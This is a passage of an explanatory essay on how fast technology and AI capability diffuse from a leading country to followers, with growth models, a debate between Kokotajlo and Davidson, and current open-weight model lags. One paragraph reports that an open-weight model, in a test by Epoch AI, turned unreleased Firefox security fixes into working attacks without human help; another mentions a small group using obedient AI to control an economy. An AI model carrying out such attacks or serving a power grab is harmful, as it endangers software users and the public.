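The ratio of the two regions' outputs never changes. Combined output still follows the hyperbolic law, and it blows up sooner than either region's output would alone. In the earlier example with a 10 percent head start and ε equal to 1, both regions now start at 5.7 percent growth and blow up after 17.5 years. Alone, the leader would take 33.3 years and the follower 36.7. The leader's share of combined output stays at 52.4 percent.

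Sharing ideas removes the advantage of size, but a region can still pull ahead by investing more. Suppose two regions have the same technology and the same amount of the fixed factor Z, but one invests a 10 percent larger share of its output. In the long run it produces 1.1^((1−θ)/θ) times as much as the other, where θ is again the fixed factor's share of income. That is only 5 percent more if θ is 2/3, but about six times as much if θ is 0.05, as it might be if machines did nearly all the work.

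### A fixed time lag

Now suppose that the follower does no research and gets each idea τ years after the leader, so that A₂(t) = A₁(t − τ). The technology ratio is then

Q = exp(g, summed over the last τ years)

This is the lag formula from the two-region model, so the ratio still rises without limit if the growth rate does. The ratio is the same whether the follower discovers or copies each idea τ years late. With a one-year lag, the ratio is 1.03 when technology grows at a continuous rate of 3 percent a year and 148 when it grows at 500 percent.

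### A fixed speed of copying

In 1966 the economists Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps proposed a different form, in which the follower closes a fixed fraction μ (mu) of the technology gap each year:

dA₂/dt = μ × (A₁ − A₂)

A follower that is further behind has more to copy and so grows faster. In Nelson and Phelps's account, a better educated workforce makes μ larger.

Dividing by A₂ gives the follower's growth rate, μ × (Q − 1). Subtracting this from the leader's gives the growth rate of the ratio:

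growth rate of Q = g − μ × (Q − 1)

When Q is small, the follower grows more slowly than the leader and Q rises. When Q is large, the follower grows faster and Q falls. If g is constant, Q settles where the two growth rates match:

Q = 1 + g/μ

If μ is 15 percent a year, the ratio is 1.2 when g is 3 percent and 7.7 when g is 100 percent. Accelerating growth therefore widens the gap when the copying speed is fixed, though far less than when the lag is fixed. If the leader's technology grows hyperbolically with an exponent ε below 1, the ratio stays below the value it would reach if g were constant, and approaches (1 − ε) × g/μ. It still goes to infinity at the leader's blow-up time.

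The follower's time lag shrinks while this happens, so a shrinking lag doesn't prove that the follower is catching up. At 3 percent growth, the follower uses technology that the leader had 6.1 years earlier, and the leader's technology is 1.2 times as good as the follower's. At 100 percent growth, the lag is only two years, but the leader's technology is 7.7 times as good.

### Copying that speeds up with growth

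Whatever speeds up invention might also speed up copying. Suppose that μ rises in proportion to the leader's growth rate, so that μ = m × g. Then

growth rate of Q = g × (1 − m × (Q − 1))

and the ratio settles at

Q = 1 + 1/m

however fast the leader grows. With m equal to 1, the leader's technology ends up twice as good as the follower's. With m equal to 5, it ends up 1.2 times as good. If the regions are otherwise the same, the leader produces 67 percent of combined output in the first case and 55 percent in the second.

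The time lag shrinks in proportion to the leader's doubling time. It equals one doubling time when m is 1 and about a quarter of one when m is 5. If the leader's technology doubled every month, the follower would be one month behind in the first case and about eight days behind in the second.

A large initial lead disappears quickly. If the leader's technology has grown by a factor M, then

A₂/A₁ = m/(m + 1) + (initial A₂/A₁ − m/(m + 1)) × M^(−(m+1))

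Suppose the leader's technology starts out ten times as good as the follower's. By the time the leader's technology has doubled, it is only 2.5 times as good as the follower's if m is 1, and 1.2 times as good if m is 5.

The table shows the ratio at which technology settles when the growth rate is constant. The lag of 6.1 years, the speed of 15 percent a year and m = 5 all imply the same ratio at 3 percent growth.

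| Growth rate of leader's technology | Shared ideas | Lag of 6.1 years | μ = 15% a year | m = 5 | m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 10% | 1 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 30% | 1 | 6.2 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 100% | 1 | 436 | 7.7 | 1.2 | 2 |

We cannot distinguish a fixed lag, a fixed speed and a rising speed with data from a period of steady growth, so anyone who uses catch-up growth since 1950 to predict diffusion after AGI has to assume one of them.

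### When the follower also does research

A follower that copies would probably do some research of its own. If it follows the same growth law as the leader in addition to copying, then

growth rate of Q = g × (1 − Q^(−ε)) − μ × (Q − 1)

For a small lead, this is approximately (ε × g − μ) × (Q − 1). If μ is fixed, the lead shrinks while ε × g is below μ and widens once ε × g exceeds it. With ε at 0.39 and μ at 15 percent a year, the lead starts to widen when the growth rate passes about 38 percent a year. So copying could look more than adequate for decades and then fail to keep the lead from widening.

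If μ is m × g instead, the lead disappears completely whenever m is larger than ε. Both m = 1 and m = 5 are well above ε when ε is 0.39. The leader keeps a permanent lead only if copying is much slower. With m at 0.1, for example, the ratio settles at about 6, compared with 11 for a follower that only copies.

### From technology to output

A region with better technology can also afford more machines, so the gap in output can be larger than the gap in technology. With the earlier production function and equal investment, if the technology ratio stays at Q, the output ratio tends to Q^(1/θ). If people still earn two-thirds of income, a technology ratio of 2 gives an output ratio of 2.8, and a technology ratio of 1.2 gives 1.3.

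The effect is much stronger when machines do nearly all the work. Suppose θ is 5 percent and the regions start with equal numbers of machines. Once the leader has a thousand times its initial number of machines, it produces about three times as much as the follower if Q is 1.2, and 40 times as much if Q is 2. So even if copying keeps pace with invention, the leader may still produce most of the output unless m is well above 1 or the follower also does its own research.

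### Can reverse engineering keep up?

Kokotajlo and Davidson disagreed about the speed of copying when they discussed the Forethought essay. Kokotajlo argued that leaks, spying and imitation happen at a human pace. If China were making progress at 100 times the normal speed, American engineers would still need about as long as they do now to buy a new Chinese product, take it apart, work out how it was built and set up production. By the time they finished, the product would be obsolete. Taken literally, his argument implies a fixed lag, which is even worse for the follower than a fixed μ.

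Davidson replies that faster invention should mean faster copying or, in the notation above, that μ rises with g. A copier starts with clues the inventor did not have, such as the physical product, a public demonstration or a published result. If AI can design a technology from scratch 100 times faster, it should also be able to design one from clues 100 times faster.

Davidson turned out to be imagining a follower with AI about as good as the leader's, while Kokotajlo was imagining one that relied on human engineers. Kokotajlo accepts that diffusion might speed up almost as much as invention if Germany, France and Brazil each had their own superintelligent workforce, but he doesn't expect them to have one in time.

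A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose μ is 15 percent a year today and AI speeds up the leader's progress a hundredfold, from 3 to 300 percent a year. The ratio of technologies then settles at the following values.

| How much AI speeds up the follower's copying | Technology ratio |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 21 |
| 10-fold | 3 |
| 100-fold | 1.2 |

A follower with somewhat worse AI would fall between the extremes. Kokotajlo uses the *AI 2027* scenario as a guide. In it, when the leader's research runs at 100 times human speed, a project six months behind has not yet matched the best human researchers. That would put the follower near the top of the table. Davidson agreed that Germany might then be unable to catch up by using Chinese AI.

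Davidson's remaining argument is that once AI software stops improving rapidly, followers will get AI about as good as the leader's. If industrial growth still has years to run, they can use that AI to copy factories and robots. Kokotajlo expects rapid software improvement and industrial growth to overlap, and the leader to be far ahead in industry within six months. Binder's estimates favor Davidson on this point. If physical capital takes a year to double, the leader's capital grows by only 41 percent in six months. It would have to double every month to grow 64-fold in that time.

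There is a little evidence that AI behind the frontier can speed up reverse engineering. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe how the research group Epoch AI tested GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The model studied security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users and worked out how to attack the flaws they repaired. It broke into six recent versions of Firefox without human help, for about $1,000 each. Such attacks previously took considerable time and expertise or special access to a frontier model. The researchers could not repeat this with Chrome. Copying a robot or a chip would also require equipment and materials, so the result supports Davidson mainly for software.

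#### Spies, sales and publications

Kokotajlo also expects the leader to become better at keeping secrets. Once AI systems do the research, few or no people will know the important details, so a foreign government will have little or no chance of recruiting someone who does. The leader would also use its AI to make its computers harder to break into.

Davidson agrees that spying and hacking would decline, but considers them a small part of diffusion. When OpenAI announced o1, an AI model trained to reason at length before answering, it published a graph of how performance rose with computation. Davidson thinks that graph alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. Companies can also train their own models on the answers of a model they can buy access to. Countries such as Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades by adopting existing technology, and they could do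 most of this openly.

Kokotajlo doubts that this would continue, because superintelligent AI would design most new products. People might not understand how these products work, or might understand them but be unable to manufacture them. This objection also depends on followers having no comparable AI.

### Factories and workers abroad

Davidson expects a lot of diffusion by default even if the United States has a large lead in AI. American companies would have abundant cognitive labor, but most of the world's manual workers, factories and raw materials are in other countries. AI is worth more when combined with these resources, so selling it abroad would be very profitable, and American AI companies would compete fiercely to do so.

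In Davidson's example, American AI shows German workers how to use German machines to build better robots. Those robots then build the next generation in Germany, so production stays spread across the world. To prevent this, the American government would have to ban sales that make American companies richer, and Chinese AI companies could take the customers. Individual companies would have little reason to hold back, since a sale that teaches foreigners something valuable reduces the United States' lead but does the seller little harm.

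Current US policy also favors exporting technology, at least outside the controls on advanced chips. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, which is about whether AI will make countries diverge as the Industrial Revolution did, lists technology exports among the ways to establish American dominance.

However, production abroad does not guarantee that knowledge or profits stay there. Kokotajlo points out that Europeans built factories, mines and railroads in their colonies, and Europe still pulled ahead. American companies could own the robots in Germany and instruct their AI not to help anyone copy them. Davidson counts the output of a factory in Germany as German output, which the German government can tax, but acknowledges that American companies might gradually buy up much of the world's physical capital.

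Whether American AI companies compete would probably decide who gains most. If several compete, German manufacturers could keep much of the profit and could hire one company's AI to copy products designed with another's. A single company could charge monopoly prices and refuse such work, and might then outgrow the world itself. Davidson thinks that if several companies compete, the United States as a whole could outgrow the world only if its government restricted trade considerably. He thinks such an effort could plausibly come from an alliance against authoritarian rivals, or from a small group that has seized power in the United States, because the group could use obedient AI to control the economy.

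### A fixed lag for poor countries

Followers can also fall behind because they are slow to use ideas that aren't secret. *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) models this for countries outside the economic frontier, where the frontier includes China as well as the rich countries. It is the technical note for Coefficient Giving's post *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026).

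In the model, a company gives a task to a machine once the machine is cheaper than a person. As machines get cheaper, the automation share rises along an S-shaped curve and growth speeds up. Poorer countries go through the same process D years later, where

D = (time for machine costs to halve) × log₂(cost disadvantage)

The cost disadvantage is the cost of machines relative to labor in the poorer country, divided by the same ratio at the frontier. If the disadvantage is tenfold and machine costs halve every three years, the lag is about ten years.

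In the central scenario, growth at the frontier rises from 2 to 18 percent a year over 15 years. To isolate the effect of the delay, Latham-Proença compares two paths for the same poor economy, one that gets the extra growth immediately and one that gets it ten years later. The gap between them widens until year 25, when the late adopter has completed the transition as well. By then the early adopter has had ten more years of the full 16 points of extra growth, so the ratio of incomes is

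exp(0.16 × 10) = 4.95

The late adopter therefore has about a fifth of the income it would have had without the delay. The frontier's lead over poor countries grows about fivefold, not counting any difference in ordinary growth rates.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The table below gives the final ratio for different lags and different shares of the remaining human tasks that machines take over.

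| Tasks automated | Final growth at the frontier | Lag of 5 years | Lag of 10 years | Lag of 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.7% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| 75% | 12.1% | 1.7 | 2.7 | 7.5 |
| 100% | 18% | 2.2 | 5.0 | 24.5 |

The 18 percent comes from Korinek and Suh's published model of a fully automated economy. Latham-Proença treats it as a benchmark, not a forecast.

#### Reasons for the lag

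Latham-Proença gives four reasons why poor countries would automate later. Rich economies do more cognitive work, which AI will probably automate first. Machines are expensive, and poor countries pay higher interest to finance them. Low wages make automation less worthwhile, since a robot that costs $50,000 a year saves money if it replaces a worker in Seattle who earns $65,000, but not one in Lilongwe who earns $2,000. Finally, poor countries often lack reliable electricity, skilled managers and factories where robots could work.

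History suggests a lag of roughly this size. Comin and Mestieri, whose estimates Latham-Proença uses, found that the internet reached poor countries about six years after rich ones, and that personal computers and cellphones reached them six to eight years after. Older technologies took longer to arrive, but the gap in how intensively countries use a technology once they have it has widened. Smartphones took about 15 years to reach half of sub-Saharan Africa.

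These reasons apply much less to a rival such as China, which already has many robots and reliable power. The model therefore gives more support to the claim that AI would leave poor countries behind than to the claim that one great power would outgrow another.

#### Objections to the fixed lag

The gap could be smaller for several reasons. Growth may barely accelerate, as most economists expect. If AI automates only cognitive work, poor countries could specialize in physical work, and Latham-Proença concedes that this would greatly weaken the conclusion. Trade could raise demand for poor countries' exports, though Latham-Proença expects that to help mainly mining and tourism. Heavy regulation in rich countries could also slow growth at the frontier.

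AI might shorten the lag directly, for instance by giving a chemical plant in Nigeria the engineering knowledge it cannot hire locally. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) credits Anton Korinek with the general point that AI could speed up its own diffusion by doing what skilled workers did for earlier technologies. In Nelson and Phelps's terms, AI would raise μ, as education does. Latham-Proença hopes for this effect but does not think it can overcome the other obstacles.

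Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft of the post, raised the opposite objection, that many poor countries never completed earlier industrial transitions. Mali's income per person was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today. A permanent lag would leave a larger gap than a ten-year lag, and Latham-Proença agrees that the model is probably too optimistic on this point.

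The formula for D also treats the lag as fixed, which is true only if machine costs keep falling at the same rate. If they halved every year instead of every three years, a tenfold cost disadvantage would delay automation by only 3.3 years, and the final ratio would be 1.7 instead of 5. If faster growth comes with proportionally faster cost declines, the growth rate times the lag stays constant, so the ratio does too, as it does when copying speeds up with growth.

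In the model, the gap stays constant after year 25. The post also describes futures where frontier growth fades and followers catch up, where poor countries grow faster than the frontier, and where growth keeps accelerating and the gap explodes. Only the last is finite-time divergence, which requires both a fixed lag and growth with no maximum.

### Calendar lag and catch-up time

A follower that relies on copying slows down as it catches up, because less remains to copy. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, builds this into a model of how long two countries could safely pause AI development. The follower's AI capability F_B rises through its own research, at speed a, and through diffusion from the leader's capability F:

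dF_B/dt = a + δ × (F − F_B)

The constant δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. The model is the same as copying at a fixed speed with the follower's own research added, except that the gap is a difference on a capability index instead of a ratio.

Gan distinguishes the calendar lag, which is how long ago the leader had the follower's current capability, from the catch-up time, which is how long the leader could stop completely and still be ahead. If the leader stops when the gap is G₀, the catch-up time is

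ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δ × G₀/a

Here u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research. If the follower was keeping pace before the leader stopped, the calendar lag was G₀/(a + δ × G₀), which is always shorter than the catch-up time. With a lag of six months and a catch-up time of 12 months, u is about 3.9, so diffusion supplies about 80 percent of the follower's progress. Gan's full calibration, in which research accelerates, gives 81 percent. Both times come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so this share is not a measurement.

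The distinction matters when the leader reaches a ceiling. The earlier calculation assumed that the follower would repeat the leader's path at full speed, and so catch up exactly one time lag after the leader stopped growing. A follower that mostly copies would take longer, and one that does no research of its own would get ever closer without catching up.

More compute shortens the catch-up time. In Gan's model, the computing capacity of both countries keeps growing during a pause. A follower that started a secret program when the pause began would catch up in 12 months. If it started 12 months into the pause, it would need 8.6 months, and if it started 24 months in, 5.7 months, even though the capability gap had not changed. A follower with as much compute as the leader would need 4.4 months even if it started when the pause began. A follower with chips in reserve can therefore be more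 dangerous to the leader than it appears from its current AI models.

If the leader instead keeps advancing at a constant speed v, the same equation implies that the gap tends to (v − a)/δ, so the follower never overtakes as long as v is at least a. If v rises and neither a nor δ rises enough to offset it, the gap widens, just as it does when growth accelerates and μ is fixed.

### Current lags in AI

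The best open-weight AI models are currently a few months behind the best AI models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag by taking an open-weight model's score on an index of many tests and finding when a publicly available proprietary model first matched it. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Amazon Ergo, the best American one, was 177 days behind.

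Other measures give similar or somewhat longer lags.

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability, when its weights came out in November 2026 | 64 days |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability, December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, general ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
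| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |

The general average is from Epoch AI. The October figure for cybersecurity is from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The last row is from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

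All of these figures are calendar lags, not catch-up times. Raschka's figure for Kimi rose from 64 to 93 days in the 29 days after its release only because no better open-weight model came out. The true lag could be longer, since the leading companies may have had private models that reached the same scores earlier. The drop in AISI's figures does not show whether copying keeps pace with invention, because the time lag also shrinks when copying has a fixed speed and the leader accelerates.

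Output depends on factories and compute as well as models, so a follower's gap in output can be larger or smaller than its gap in models. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, a sevenfold difference. The difference in software is much smaller. If software efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year, as Tadepalli estimates, a lag of 93 days leaves the follower's software about 21 percent less efficient. A country with an equally good model but a seventh of the chips could run only a seventh as many AI workers, although some chips in the United States serve customers elsewhere.

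A lag of a few months on an index of test scores can also understate the difference in how well models do useful work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an experiment in which Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. No model reliably met Epoch's standards. The proprietary models did best on well-defined tasks like coding and data analysis, while the open-weight models struggled even with those.

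Countries with access to the same model use it to very different degrees, so access alone does not ensure heavy use. Appel and colleagues divided each country's share of the use of Anthropic's Claude by its share of the world's working-age population. The ratio was 4.6 for Singapore, 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria. These figures are from 2025 and cover only one company's chatbot.
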